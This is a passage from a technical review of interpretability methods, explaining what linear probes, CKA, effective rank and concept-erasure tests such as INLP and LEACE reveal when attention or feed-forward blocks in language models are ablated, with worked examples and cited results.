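Zeroing the keys makes attention take an even average over the visible tokens. Late in a text, this average hardly changes from one token to the next because each new token has little weight (0.2% at token 500), so the block adds almost the same vector to all later tokens. Centring removes a shared vector, so the centred rank within a text should be close to what it would be with no attention output, while the uncentred rank may be lower. Across texts, the last-token states would still differ even if all prompts ended with the same token, because each text has its own average. These differences would mostly reflect the general content of the texts, since averaging cancels much of what is specific to single words.

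The theory doesn't predict whether zeroing feed-forward outputs raises or lowers the rank. Skip connections should prevent a full collapse, but the result otherwise depends on which directions contained the removed output's variance. Suppose that the rest of the stream has a variance of 1 in each of 50 directions, and that the feed-forward output is uncorrelated with it. If that output has a variance of 1 in each of 50 other directions, removing it lowers the participation ratio from 100 to 50. If it instead has a variance of 50 in a single direction that the stream already uses, removing it raises the ratio from 3.8 to 50. Feed-forward outputs have high rank, which makes a fall more likely in most layers, but a rise is likely where the block creates very large states and the sample includes them.

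Within a text, removing feed-forward outputs will probably lower the rank more than removing attention outputs, provided that no very large states dominate the measurement. Across last tokens, the order could be reversed. Ablating only some layers would weaken the predictions about attention, because the remaining layers can still bring in information from other tokens. Roll and colleagues' ablations of Gemma 3 1B, for example, left the later half of the network intact, so the collapse theorem can't explain the fourfold difference in rank loss they found between attention and feed-forward ablations. A difference in dose could produce such a gap.

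## Why can probe accuracy hold steady when a block has been removed?

Hidden-state divergence, linear CKA and effective rank describe the states as a whole, while a linear probe tests for one chosen property, such as whether a noun is singular or plural. If probe accuracy falls only from 95% to 94% after an ablation, the block may have had little to do with that property, but many other explanations also fit the result. Which explanations are possible depends partly on whether the researchers retrained the probe.

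### Fixed and refitted probes

Researchers train a fixed probe on the intact model's states and apply it unchanged to the ablated model's states. For a refitted probe, they train the probe again on the ablated states. In both cases, they should measure accuracy on texts they didn't use for training.

A probe computes the score w·x + b from a hidden state x, so displacing x by Δ changes a fixed probe's score by w·Δ. Tsatsos (2026) points out in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* that movement perpendicular to w has no effect on the score. A large displacement can therefore leave a fixed probe's accuracy unchanged, even though a small one along w can sharply reduce it. A refitted probe can use any direction, so with enough training data its accuracy falls only if no direction separates the classes as well as before.

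The four nouns in the CKA example have states (2, 1), (2, −1), (−2, 1) and (−2, −1), and the second coordinate separates singular from plural. If an ablation adds (0, 3) to every state, all four second coordinates become positive. The fixed probe then gives every noun the same label and is right half the time, but a probe refitted to the new states is still right every time. Such shifts are likely because removing a block also removes its average output from every state. Centring the original and ablated states before applying the fixed probe corrects for this. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026) cites work on compressed models in which this correction restored most of the detections that a fixed probe had lost.

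Most direct comparisons of fixed and refitted probes come from models that were trained further, not ablated. In *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*, Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026) tested whether a probe could identify which task a prompt had assigned to a given name. During reinforcement learning on code, accuracy fell from 0.864 to 0.714 for the fixed probe and to 0.792 for the refitted one, so refitting recovered about half of the loss. In *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026), the accuracy of fixed probes fell almost to chance within 1,500 training steps, although the information was still fully recoverable. Undoing a rotation of the states recovered only about half of the change.

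Fixed probes can also keep working after hidden states change substantially. Tsatsos trained probes to detect harmful requests in four base models and applied them unchanged to two later versions of each. The direction from the average safe prompt to the average unsafe one had rotated by 17 to 35 degrees. But the probes' AUC, the probability that a random unsafe prompt scores higher than a random safe one, changed by only −0.011 to +0.027.

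Running both probes narrows down the explanation:

| Fixed probe | Refitted probe | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Steady | Steady | The classes are still separate along the original direction |
| Falls | Steady | The information is still linearly decodable, but in a different place or direction |
| Falls | Falls | The states have lost some linear decodability |
| Steady | Falls | The refitted probe had too little training data, since it could have used the old weights |

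A refitted probe alone cannot distinguish the first two rows. *Revisiting Continual Learning in Language Models* (2026) makes the same point about models trained on a series of tasks, where a new probe can be highly accurate whether the representation stayed the same or shifted.

### Information that bypasses the block

The skip connection carries the outputs of earlier blocks around the removed one. If a feed-forward block outputs zero, the state after it is identical to the state before it, so a probe refitted right after the block has the same accuracy as a probe right before the block in the intact model. One can therefore measure the drop at that location without ablating anything, by probing the intact model on both sides of the block. If accuracy is 94% before the block and 95% after it, removing the block can't lower accuracy there by more than one point, however much the block contributes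 to other properties.

Token embeddings encode some properties before any block runs. The embedding of "dogs" shows that the word is plural, so a probe for a noun's own number could do well even with no blocks. A probe for the previous noun's number depends on attention, because that information has to come from another token.

In a task where the contents of boxes change as the text goes on, Ravulapalli and Chadha found that probes identified the initial contents with an accuracy of 0.54 to 0.87, but the current contents with only 0.00 to 0.29. An ablation study that used the initial contents as labels would mostly test whether the model still holds words from the prompt.

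A classifier that uses only the words of the text shows how much of a probe's accuracy could come from those words. Tsatsos's probes beat such classifiers by 0.15 to 0.20 in AUC on prompts where harmless requests contain alarming words ("How can I kill a Python process?"). On a second set of prompts, the advantage ranged from 0.03 to 0.20. An ablation doesn't change the text, so as long as the embeddings remain in the residual stream, a refitted probe will probably stay near the level of the text-only classifier.

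### Copies and reconstructions

A block may also write information that the residual stream holds elsewhere. *Transformers Learn Two Competing Sorting Algorithms, and Only One Length-Generalizes* (2026) studied two-layer transformers trained to sort sequences. It deleted the first attention block's output from the stream, but only after the first feed-forward block had used it. Most of the models still gave the same answers, because the feed-forward output already carried the relevant information. An ordinary attention ablation is more severe because it also removes the attention output from the feed-forward block's input.

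In *Diffused Redundancy in Pre-trained Representations*, Nanda, Speicher and colleagues (2023) measured how much redundancy a single layer contains. They kept a random 20% of the 2,048 neurons in the second-to-last layer of ResNet50, an image network, and trained a new probe on them. On CIFAR-10, which has ten classes of image, the probe's accuracy was within 5% of that for the full layer. The experiment removed neurons from one layer rather than whole blocks, but it shows that a retrained probe can stay accurate without most of a layer's neurons.

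Redundancy can differ between layers of the same language model. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) removed up to eight directions that encoded a truth label. New probes still reached 0.91 to 1.00 at layer 24, but at layer 32 they fell to about 0.6 when the ablation removed two, four or eight directions.

Later blocks can also make lost information decodable again. *Amnesic Probing* (2020) removed the directions that linear classifiers used to identify parts of speech from one layer of BERT, then trained new probes on the layers after it. These probes scored only 5.72 to 12.69 points below their normal accuracy when the directions were removed from one of the first seven layers, compared with 16.57 to 46.39 points below when they were removed from a later layer.

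The removal deleted only the information a linear classifier could use, so the later layers could convert what remained into a linear form instead of recreating the information from nothing. The result also depended on whether BERT's input included the word itself. When a mask token replaced the word, later probes reached only 32.7% to 42.1% accuracy after removal from the second layer.

Steady probe accuracy differs from the logit recovery that McGrath and colleagues found. Much of that recovery may come from the counterweights that Ahmad and colleagues described, whose output opposes a signal and shrinks when that signal weakens. Because this output also carries information about the signal, the logit could recover while the residual stream contains less for a probe to decode.

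Probing at several depths helps distinguish these explanations. If accuracy drops right after the ablated block but returns to the intact model's level in later layers, later blocks have restored the information. If accuracy never drops, the information was already in the residual stream before the ablated block.

### Coarse labels, ceilings and majority classes

Probe accuracy measures how often the probe is right, so it can stay almost the same when an ablation brings the classes closer together. Suppose two equally common classes have normally distributed scores, with averages 10 standard deviations apart. A probe can then classify almost every example correctly. If an ablation halves the distance between the averages, accuracy is still 99.4%. Halving the distance again lowers accuracy to 89.4%.

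Jiang found a difference between layers that probe accuracy did not show. In a small Mamba model trained to track how deeply brackets were nested, probes scored 1.000 at two neighbouring layers. Deleting the probe's direction at one layer removed 12% to 14% of the model's advantage over guessing, but deleting it at the other caused no loss.

Probe accuracy can also hide damage when the labels have few classes. A probe that separates nouns from verbs may stay 99% accurate after the states have lost the distinctions among kinds of noun. In Nanda and colleagues' experiments, ResNet50 could lose 90% of its neurons and keep at least 90% of its probe accuracy on CIFAR-10, but it could lose only 50% of its neurons on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes. The number of classes doesn't fully explain the difference, because ResNet50 could lose as many neurons on a dataset of 37 pet breeds as on CIFAR-10.

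Unequal class sizes can also keep probe accuracy high after a block is removed. If 95% of the nouns in a test are singular, a probe that always predicts "singular" scores 95%. A drop from 97% to 95.5% is therefore small, but it removes three quarters of the probe's advantage over that baseline. Balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies for each class, makes such losses visible. Jiang reports both measures for a probe that counted open brackets in Python code, where they differed by up to 0.55.

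### Statistical resolution

Random variation can be as large as the drop itself. If a probe has accuracy p on n independent test items, the standard error is

√(p(1 − p) / n)

At 90% accuracy on 500 items, this is 1.3 percentage points, so the 95% confidence interval runs from about 87.4% to 92.6%.

Testing both models on the same items makes the comparison more precise. What matters then is how many items the probe gets right only before the ablation (call this number B) and only after it (A). The drop is (B − A)/n, with a standard error of

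√(B + A − (B − A)² / n) / n

Suppose B = 15 and A = 5 on 500 items. The drop is 2 points, with a 95% interval from 0.3 to 3.7. If B = 35 and A = 25, the drop is again 2 points, but the interval runs from −1.0 to 5.0.

A drop in probe accuracy that is not statistically significant does not show that nothing changed. Ravulapalli and Chadha give the same warning about a probe whose accuracy showed no clear trend during training. If a report claims that the drop is smaller than 2 points, the whole confidence interval should lie below 2 points. This takes about 1,500 items if the measured drop is 1 point and 4% of the items change between right and wrong.

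The items should also be independent. Five hundred nouns from 50 sentences provide less information than 500 from separate texts. Repeating the test on different splits of the same data does not solve this. Tsatsos used eight splits, any two of which shared six of their seven groups of training prompts, and warns that the resulting intervals are too narrow.

### Conclusions that probe accuracy does not support

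If a refitted probe still performs well above chance and above suitable controls, its label is still decodable, so a small drop in accuracy doesn't show that the feature is absent. The ablation may still have damaged the feature by moving the classes closer together or removing some redundant copies of the information that distinguishes them.

A small drop also does not show that other features survived. Suppose the model gives two coordinates the same sign when a subject and verb agree, as in (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and opposite signs when they don't, as in (1, −1) and (−1, 1). Logistic regression finds no useful direction, so it can only guess. If an ablation then deletes one of the coordinates, the information is gone, but the linear probe's accuracy stays at 50%. A nonlinear probe would detect this loss. However, Jiang notes that an attempt to erase such information may block one nonlinear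 classifier without blocking another.

Probe accuracy can also drop sharply when the hidden states still contain the information. A fixed probe can fail because the states have shifted or rotated, and a refitted linear probe can fail because the information is now encoded nonlinearly. *From Recovery to Drop-off* (2026), a study of how vision-language models represent distance in images, warns that comparisons of linear decodability between models confuse how much information the states contain with how linearly they encode it. An intact model and an ablated one can differ in both respects.

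### What the probe learns by itself

High accuracy can also come partly from the probe's own training. With 20 training prompts and 1,000 coordinates, a linear probe can almost always fit even random labels perfectly. Testing on new texts can reveal this kind of memorisation, but not when the probe has memorised a label for each word and the same words appear in the test texts.

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed measuring this with selectivity, which is a probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on a control task. For a probe that predicts parts of speech, the control task gives every distinct word one of the 45 tags at random and keeps that tag wherever the word appears, so the probe can succeed only by memorising each word's tag.

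"Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks" reports results for probes trained on ELMo, a language model from before transformers became standard. A linear probe scored 97.2% on real part-of-speech tags and 71.2% on random ones. The difference, called selectivity, was 26.0 points. A probe with one hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of only 4.5 points. The more flexible probe's high accuracy was therefore weaker evidence that ELMo's representations encode grammar.

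Two sets of states can also rank differently by selectivity than by accuracy. The linear probe was 0.6 points less accurate on ELMo's second layer than on its first, but 5.4 points more selective. Hewitt and Liang suggest that the probe can read word identity more easily from the first layer and uses it to guess the part of speech.

The same could happen after an ablation that removes contextual information but leaves word identity in the stream. Part-of-speech accuracy might barely fall even if the ablation removed everything the network had learned about context. When Hewitt and Liang replaced ELMo's trained layers with an untrained network on top of its context-free word vectors, a linear part-of-speech probe still scored 96.3%, only 0.9 points below its score on the trained first layer. The gap was 9.8 points on a harder task, identifying which word each word depends on grammatically.

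*Probing via Prompting* (2022) raises an objection to control tasks. Its prompt-based probe scored 74.48% on the random tags, although other tests suggested it was the most selective probe in the comparison. Accuracy on random tags depends partly on how clearly the states encode word identity, so it does not measure the probe's capacity alone. This can be useful in an ablation study, because if researchers use the same kind of probe before and after, a change in control accuracy suggests that word identity has become easier or harder to decode.

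The control has to match the shortcut the probe might use. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict whether inserting a hidden state from a model's step-by-step reasoning would rescue a direct answer. States from early steps worked more often, so a probe could score well just by recognising which step a state came from. To rule this out, one control shuffled the labels among states from the same step. All 50 probes in the main analysis beat this control, by an average of 0.284 AUC in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 in Qwen 2.5 7B.

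### Linear CKA as an average over many labels

Probing for one label leaves others untested. Harvey, Lipshutz and Williams (2024) show in *What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information* that linear CKA can be understood as an average over many possible labels.

Let X and Y be the centred intact and ablated states of n tokens, and let z be a list of n target numbers, one per token. A linear readout predicts the targets as Xw. Harvey and colleagues choose the weights w that make these predictions line up with z as well as possible, subject to a penalty on large weights:

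maximise (1/n) z·(Xw) − (b/2)‖w‖²

Here b sets the strength of the penalty. The solution is w = Xᵀz / (nb), which gives the predictions

Xw = XXᵀz / (nb)

A separate readout for the ablated states gives the predictions YYᵀz / (nb). The inner product of the two sets of predictions measures how well they agree. Averaged over random targets that are uncorrelated between tokens and have variance 1, it equals ‖YᵀX‖² / (nb)². Dividing this average by the square root of the product of the corresponding averages for X with itself and Y with itself gives exactly linear CKA.

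This average can hide the loss of a single label. For the four nouns, leaving out the constant factor, the agreement of the intact states with themselves is 256 for grammatical role and 16 for number. Number therefore accounts for only 6% of the total, although a probe can decode both labels perfectly. Deleting one coordinate at a time produces disagreement in both directions:

| Ablation | Linear CKA | Refitted probe for role | Refitted probe for number |
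|---|---|---|---|
| Delete the number coordinate | 0.97 | 100% | 50% |
| Delete the role coordinate | 0.24 | 50% | 100% |

A study that probed only for number would find total loss where CKA is high and no loss where it is low.

The penalty explains part of the disagreement. A probe needs large weights to read a label from a direction in which the states barely differ, and the penalty discourages large weights. Harvey and colleagues show that penalising the size of the predictions instead gives a similarity score based on CCA, in which all directions count equally. A weakly penalised probe is closer to the CCA case, so it can use small components that hardly affect CKA. The comparison is only approximate, because their theory covers linear regression, while most probing studies use classifiers.

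CKA also measures whether two readouts make similar predictions, regardless of whether they are correct, and it gives random labels the same weight as meaningful ones. Nanda and colleagues saw the effect of this when they compared random subsets of neurons with the full layer. CKA barely depended on which set of images they used, while the loss of probe accuracy varied widely.

Harvey and colleagues also derive the best and worst agreement over all possible targets of a fixed size. After the number coordinate is deleted, the best case for the four nouns is still 256, which the role label achieves. The worst case is less useful for centred states because it can never be above zero, since a target that is the same for every token always gives zero.

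## Does the model still use the information that a probe can read?

A probe and the model's later layers read the same hidden states but may use different directions in them. Information is available if a classifier can extract it, and the model uses it if changing it would change the output. For example, suppose a final hidden state has two coordinates. The output layer gives weight only to the first, and only the second encodes whether a noun is singular or plural. A probe for singular or plural will always be right, but deleting the second coordinate will not change any of the model's predictions.

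Trained models show similar gaps. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and Sinha (2026) studied an existing probe that reads from Gemma 2 9B whether a statement is true. They split the hidden states into features with a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites each state as a sum of a few learned directions. Ablating features that both the probe and the model used flipped the output in up to 27% of cases. Ablating equally large features that only the probe used flipped it in 6% of cases, and ablating random features flipped it in 1%. The gap differs between models. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) reports that probes could often identify a concept's parent category in Qwen3 14B, but the directions they found had only weak control over the model's word predictions. In two Llama models, both the identification and the control were fairly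 strong.

### Erasing a property and letting the model continue

*Amnesic Probing* introduced the standard test of use. It deletes a property from the hidden states, lets the model continue from the edited states, and measures how much worse the predictions become. For the deletion it relies on iterative nullspace projection (INLP), which Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020) developed in *Null It Out* to remove attributes such as gender from text representations. For a property with two classes, INLP works as follows:

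1. Train a linear classifier to predict the property from the states, and scale its weight vector to length 1. Call the result ŵ.
2. Subtract from every state x its component along ŵ, which gives x′ = x − (x·ŵ)ŵ. The classifier now gives every state the same score, so it is useless.
3. Train a new classifier on the edited states. It often still beats guessing, because several directions can each carry part of the same property. Delete its direction too.
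4. Repeat until a new classifier does no better than always predicting the most common label.

With more classes, each classifier has several weight vectors, and each round deletes all of them. The researcher then combines all the deletions into one projection matrix and applies it to the states while the model runs.

INLP removes only information that a linear classifier can use. Ravfogel and colleagues tested it on vectors for words with male or female associations. A linear classifier's accuracy fell from 100% to 49.3%, but a small nonlinear network still predicted the gender association correctly 85.0% of the time.

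*Amnesic Probing* applied the test to the last layer of BERT. The input included the word to be predicted, so the intact model was right 94% of the time. Deleting many directions damages the model regardless of what information they contain, so the paper also deleted the same number of random directions as a control.

| Property | Probe accuracy before deletion | Directions deleted, of 768 | Word accuracy after deletion | Word accuracy after random deletion |
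|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.0% | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Part of speech, 45 classes | 89.5% | 585 | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Part of speech, 12 classes | 92.3% | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Type of named entity | 93.5% | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of a phrase | 83.1% | 22 | 94.3% | 93.9% |

Phrase boundaries are the clearest case of information that is available but unused. Probes identified them far more accurately than guessing, which was right about 59% of the time, but BERT predicted words equally well without them. This applies only to the last layer, since earlier layers may already have used the boundaries. Across the six properties, probe accuracy had almost no correlation with the loss from deletion, but this is weak evidence by itself. With six data points, a rank correlation must be nearly 0.9 to be statistically significant.

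The first row shows a weakness of INLP, which deleted almost every direction, so random deletion did nearly as much harm. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer, 2025) repeated three of the tests, and random deletion was even more harmful than INLP for two of the properties. The paper then tried two methods that delete at most one direction per class. Mean projection deletes the directions between the average state of each class and the average of all the others. LEACE also uses the labels, needs no repeated rounds of training, and is proven to remove all linear information about the property.

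For the 45 parts of speech, these methods cut probe accuracy to between 16% and 17%, close to the 13% that comes from always predicting the most common class. Word accuracy fell to 65.4% with mean projection and 71.0% with LEACE, compared with about 94% after random deletion. BERT's last layer therefore uses part-of-speech information, but removing it lowers word accuracy by 23 to 29 points rather than the 82 in the table. For grammatical relations, the drop is between 7 and 15 points rather than 87.

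As a further control, Dobrzeniecka and colleagues gave the correct labels back to the model as extra inputs and retrained its output. Accuracy returned to about 97% after mean projection or LEACE, but reached only 87% after INLP had deleted the grammatical relations, so INLP had also removed other useful information.

Even LEACE's guarantee covers only the data used to calculate the deletion. *When a Conceptor Complement Becomes Gain* (2026) fitted the deletion on 120 examples and tested new probes on others. Balanced accuracy fell from 0.893 to 0.663, still well above 0.5. Removing twenty directions with INLP gave 0.669. Anyone who runs an erasure test therefore needs to report how accurately a new probe can still read the information afterwards.

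### Deleting a single direction

Many studies delete only the direction of one probe, without repeating the procedure. They take a large loss of task accuracy as evidence that the model needs the property, and no loss as evidence that it doesn't. Jiang shows that neither conclusion follows, because the property usually remains in the hidden states after the deletion.

The experiments used small sequence models with four layers and 128 coordinates, including a transformer, two versions of Mamba and two older recurrent designs. The models learned three tasks. In Parity, the model reads a string of zeros and ones and reports at each position whether the number of ones so far is odd. In S₃, it tracks the order of three objects as they swap places. In the third task, it reports how deeply the current bracket is nested.

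After deleting the probe's direction, Jiang trained a new probe on the edited states. Probe accuracy stayed at 1.000 for the transformer's first layer on the bracket task and went from 0.987 to 0.988 for Mamba's last layer on Parity. In 58 of 60 such tests, accuracy after the deletion was within 0.02 of its original value.

Jiang explains this with a hidden state that holds the same label y twice, h = (y, y). If the probe reads the first coordinate, deleting that coordinate's direction leaves (0, y), and a new probe can read y from the second. If the model's later layers use the first coordinate, the model fails the task although y is still available. If they use the second, its answers don't change, although it may need y for every one of them.

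The probe in this example reads only one copy. A probe that weighted two exact copies equally would have the direction (1, 1), and deleting that direction would remove the information in both. In real states, some copies are noisier. Let y be 1 or −1, and let each of two coordinates equal y plus random noise, with standard deviations of 0.1 and 0.2. The best linear probe weights the cleaner copy four times as heavily. Deleting that probe's direction leaves the direction (1, −4), along which the two classes are still 7.4 standard deviations apart, so a new probe is right 99.99% of the time. Deleting (1, 1), the direction between the two class averages, leaves nothing for a linear probe to find, which is also why mean projection needs so few directions.

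In Jiang's small models, deleting one direction reduced task accuracy by nearly a third for brackets but by at most 4.9% for Parity and S₃. An appendix reports losses of 19% and 32% for two of the Parity models, which is hard to reconcile with that maximum. Someone who used the small losses to judge whether the models needed the Parity and S₃ labels would have concluded that they hardly depended on them.

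### Deleting every direction a probe can find

Jiang then used INLP to remove one direction at a time, up to 100 in the small models and 256 in two pretrained ones. The loss is a share of the model's advantage over guessing, as in Hinostroza and colleagues' relevance score. In nine of the ten combinations of model and task for Parity and S₃, the loss was now between 0.78 and 0.98, compared with at most 0.04 when the same number of random directions was removed.

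Jiang fine-tuned the pretrained models, Pythia-160M and Mamba-130M, on Parity and the bracket task. The reported figures are averages over four training runs. Chance accuracy for the probe is 0.50 on Parity and about 0.09 on brackets.

| Model and task | Probe accuracy before | New probe after INLP | Loss after INLP | Loss after random deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M, Parity | 0.981 | 0.538 | 0.71 | 0.024 |
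| Mamba-130M, Parity | 0.980 | 0.635 | 0.89 | 0.013 |
| Pythia-160M, brackets | 0.985 | 0.420 | 0.92 | 0.418 |
| Mamba-130M, brackets | 0.987 | 0.492 | 0.71 | 0.103 |

On Parity, the difference from random deletion is large, although the training runs varied a lot (standard deviation 0.35 for Pythia and 0.19 for Mamba). The erasure was also incomplete. Only 4 of the 16 runs reached chance before the limit, because wider models hold the label in more directions. Jiang therefore treats the losses as lower bounds on the effect of complete erasure. On the bracket task, deleting 256 random directions, a third of Pythia's 768 dimensions, was itself destructive.

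The Parity results are less informative than they look, partly because the random subspaces used as controls matched the number of deleted directions but not how much the states vary along them. Jiang did match variance in the single-direction controls, and deleting those did almost no harm.

The choice of layer also affects what the results show. Jiang erased each label at the first layer where probes could read it well, which for Parity and S₃ was usually the last layer. Only a normalisation step and an output layer normally follow, and the output layer is a linear classifier for the same label. Erasing the label so that no linear classifier can read it must therefore ruin the answers, and a large drop in performance there mainly confirms that the erasure worked. The transformer on the bracket task is a better test, because probes could already read the depth after the first of its four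 layers. Deleting 32 directions at that point reduced performance by 0.83, compared with 0.04 for random directions.

One small Mamba model is puzzling for the same reason. After INLP removed only 23 directions, a new probe scored 0.514 on Parity, but the model still solved the task with no loss. Jiang presents this as the one case in which the label was linearly undecodable and the model didn't need it at that layer. But this was the last layer, and normalisation rarely changes which of two answers scores higher, so if the model's answers were still right, the output layer must have decoded the label almost linearly. More likely, some of the label remained in a direction with little variance, which Jiang's probes could miss because they penalised large weights. A probe at chance level may therefore have missed information that the model uses.

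The layer where a probe is most accurate is also a poor guide to where the model depends on the property. In the fine-tuned Pythia-160M, probes for bracket depth were most accurate at the last of 12 layers, but deleting one direction did the most harm four layers earlier. *LEACE* (2023) found the reverse order in BERT using complete linear erasure. Part-of-speech probes do best in fairly early layers, but erasing part of speech had little effect before layer 8 and the largest effect in layer 11.

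### Steady probe gains and worse forecasts without attention

The experiments so far deleted directions, but Kim and Kim (2026) removed whole blocks in *Tokenization and Architecture Jointly Allocate Component Roles in Time Series Transformers*. This makes their study the closest of these to an attention or feed-forward ablation in a language model. Their main model, PatchTST, forecasts time series such as electricity use or weather readings, and each of its tokens is 16 consecutive values.

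They trained linear probes on the token embeddings and on the hidden states after the first attention block and after the first feed-forward block. The probes predicted the variance of a token's own 16 values, their roughness from one value to the next, and how evenly they spread over different frequencies. A linear probe can't compute these properties from the embedding, so any rise in accuracy after a block shows that the block has made them easier to read.

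Kim and Kim then set the attention output to zero in every layer of the trained model and fitted new probes. They also trained a separate model without attention from the start. The table gives averages over eight datasets, with gains in percentage points and errors relative to the intact model.

| Model | Gain after attention | Gain after feed-forward | Total gain | Forecast error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
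| Intact | 6.4 | 20.4 | 26.7 | – |
| Attention zeroed after training | 0 | 27.4 | 27.4 | +14.4% |
| Trained without attention | 0 | 28.8 | 28.8 | +2.0% |

Zeroing attention made forecasts clearly worse, even though attention had added little to probe accuracy in total. On one dataset, ETTm2, it had added just 0.2 points, but zeroing it still raised the forecast error by 11.4%.

The three properties depend only on a token's own values, so the feed-forward block can compute them without attention. Zeroing attention could still have hurt the model's performance for two reasons. It may have removed information about the rest of the series, which these probes did not test, and it gave the later weights unfamiliar inputs. The model trained without attention did much better, which fits the second explanation, but it could also have learned another way to get information about the rest of the series.

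Probing and ablation can rank the blocks in opposite orders. When Kim and Kim trained PatchTST with one value per token, attention raised probe accuracy by 10.9 points and the feed-forward block raised it by 2.3. But zeroing the feed-forward blocks did more harm than zeroing attention on all four datasets. On ETTh1, it raised the error by 41.4%, compared with 5.8% for attention.

They also tried to find out whether PatchTST uses the three properties by erasing each of them with INLP. As a stricter control than deleting random directions, they shuffled the labels, ran INLP until it had deleted the same number of directions, and compared the harm per unit of squared length removed from the states. In the nine tests on models with 128 coordinates, INLP deleted between 33% and 94% of the dimensions. Erasing the real property did more harm than the control in six tests and less in three, but most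 of the differences were small compared with the variation between training runs, so the test was inconclusive. Deleting the same number of directions can also remove very different amounts of squared length. In one case, INLP removed 53% of the states' total squared length with the real labels and 32% with the shuffled labels.

### What similarity measures respond to

Hidden-state divergence, CKA and effective rank have a more basic limitation than probes because they depend only on the hidden states, not on the weights of the later layers. Hayne, Jung and Carter (2024), in *Does Representation Similarity Capture Function Similarity?*, tested how much this matters for similarity measures, including CKA, Procrustes distance and variants of CCA.

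Researchers ablated groups of units that were thought to carry information. For each ablation, they recorded the change in the network's performance, which indicates what information the network uses, and the change in a linear decoder's performance, which indicates what information is available. They then checked how well each similarity measure tracked the two changes. Every measure was more sensitive to changes in decodability than to changes in network performance. CKA and Procrustes distance did better than the CCA variants on average, but their advantage was smaller for network performance.

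This result matters more because the units that help a decoder aren't necessarily the ones the network depends on. In four image networks, including AlexNet and ResNet101, *Much Easier Said than Done* (Hayne et al., 2022) found only a weak relationship between how much units help a decoder and how much ablating them harms the network. Selectivity and average activity together predicted the harm from ablating a group of units better than selectivity alone.

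Later work adds some support for CKA. *Evaluating Representational Similarity Measures from the Lens of Functional Correspondence* (Bo, Soni and colleagues, 2024) compared eight measures and found that linear CKA and Procrustes distance agreed best with measures of behaviour. This does not overturn the earlier result, because a measure can agree with behaviour better than the others do and still be more sensitive to available information than to the information the model uses.

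In *Decoding Alignment without Encoding Alignment*, Bertram, Dyballa and colleagues trained networks to recognise handwritten digits and used an extra training objective to change how the neurons formed groups. CKA and Procrustes scores did not change significantly, but the networks differed in their internal wiring and in which parts of the input influenced their answers.

Hidden states can also change while the output stays the same. *Not All Solutions Are Created Equal* (2025) shows this mathematically for two-layer linear networks. It is possible basically because multiplying one hidden coordinate by 100 and dividing the weight applied to it by 100 leaves the output exactly the same. If the network had two hidden coordinates with equal variance, CKA between the old and new states would be only 0.71. An ablation can't produce this particular case, because the later weights stay fixed and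 can't make up for the change in scale.

### From deleted directions to missing blocks

Even after a researcher removes a whole attention or feed-forward block, the information a probe can read can differ from the information the model uses. A refitted probe may stay accurate by reading a copy of the information that no later layer uses.

If ablating a block lowers both probe accuracy and task performance, that is much weaker evidence that the model uses the probed property than a drop in performance after a successful erasure. An erasure test tries to delete one property and leave everything else alone, whereas a block's output usually carries many properties. If the block supplied both a noun's number and the topic of the text, removing it could lower a number probe's accuracy and worsen the model's predictions, even if the predictions worsened only because the topic was missing.

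The effect sizes don't transfer either. In Jiang's experiments, the probed label was the answer the model had learned to give, so there was bound to be somewhere in the network where deleting it hurt performance. In a language model, grammatical number affects only some predictions. Kim and Kim did remove whole blocks, but from small forecasting models with a linear output layer, and their probes covered a narrow set of properties. Their result shows that probe accuracy can hold steady while performance falls, but it doesn't show how often this happens in language models.

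To test whether an ablated language model still uses grammatical number, one could erase number from its hidden states and compare the drop in accuracy with the drop in the intact model. The erasure would have to be fitted to the ablated states, for the same reason that a probe needs refitting. If erasing number lowers accuracy on subject-verb agreement from 95% to 60% in the intact model and from 90% to 58% in the ablated one, both depend on number at that layer. If the ablated model stays at 90%, and a new probe can no longer read number from its states, the model is probably choosing the right verb form in some other way. The test is poorly suited to the most severe ablations, because accuracy has little room to fall if it is already close to chance.

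## What did these measures show when attention and feed-forward weights were zeroed?

Roll and colleagues made the most direct use of all four measures on ablated language models, although only as a side check in a study of behaviour. They wanted to know whether damage to different parts of a model produces different kinds of faulty text, much as damage to different brain areas produces different aphasias (language impairments caused by brain injury). Earlier studies, including *Component-Level Lesioning of Language Models Reveals Clinically Aligned Aphasia Phenotypes* (2026), had reported that damaged language models reproduce particular human aphasias, and Roll and colleagues tested that claim more strictly.

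### The behavioural experiment

The main experiment covered five models of about a billion parameters each: Llama 3.2 1B and OLMo 2 1B, both with and without instruction tuning, and the instruction-tuned Gemma 3 1B. Each ablation zeroed 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of one weight matrix in one layer, and the intact models served as the 0% level. Across the seven matrices and all the layers, this gave 2,528 ablated models. Each one answered 20 short prompts, such as requests to describe a childhood memory or repeat a sentence. The models generated at most 80 tokens per prompt, always taking the most probable next token.

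Another language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, then marked each answer for 21 symptoms, such as unclear meaning, repetition or drifting off topic. The symptoms come from the Text Aphasia Battery, a text-only test adapted from a clinical one. Of the 112,426 scored answers, the main tests use the 44,527 that remain after removing repeats.

At least one symptom appeared in 59.4% of answers after feed-forward ablations, slightly more than the 56.8% after attention ablations. Roll and colleagues were more interested in the mix of symptoms, so they described each ablation by a profile of its 21 symptom rates and measured the L2 distance between profiles in percentage points. When they compared ablations with the same model, layer and severity, the average feed-forward profile was 3.7 points from the average attention profile (95% interval 2.5 to 5.7). At full severity, the distance was 8.1 points. The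 clearest single difference was that feed-forward ablations made the meaning unclear 2.7 points more often.

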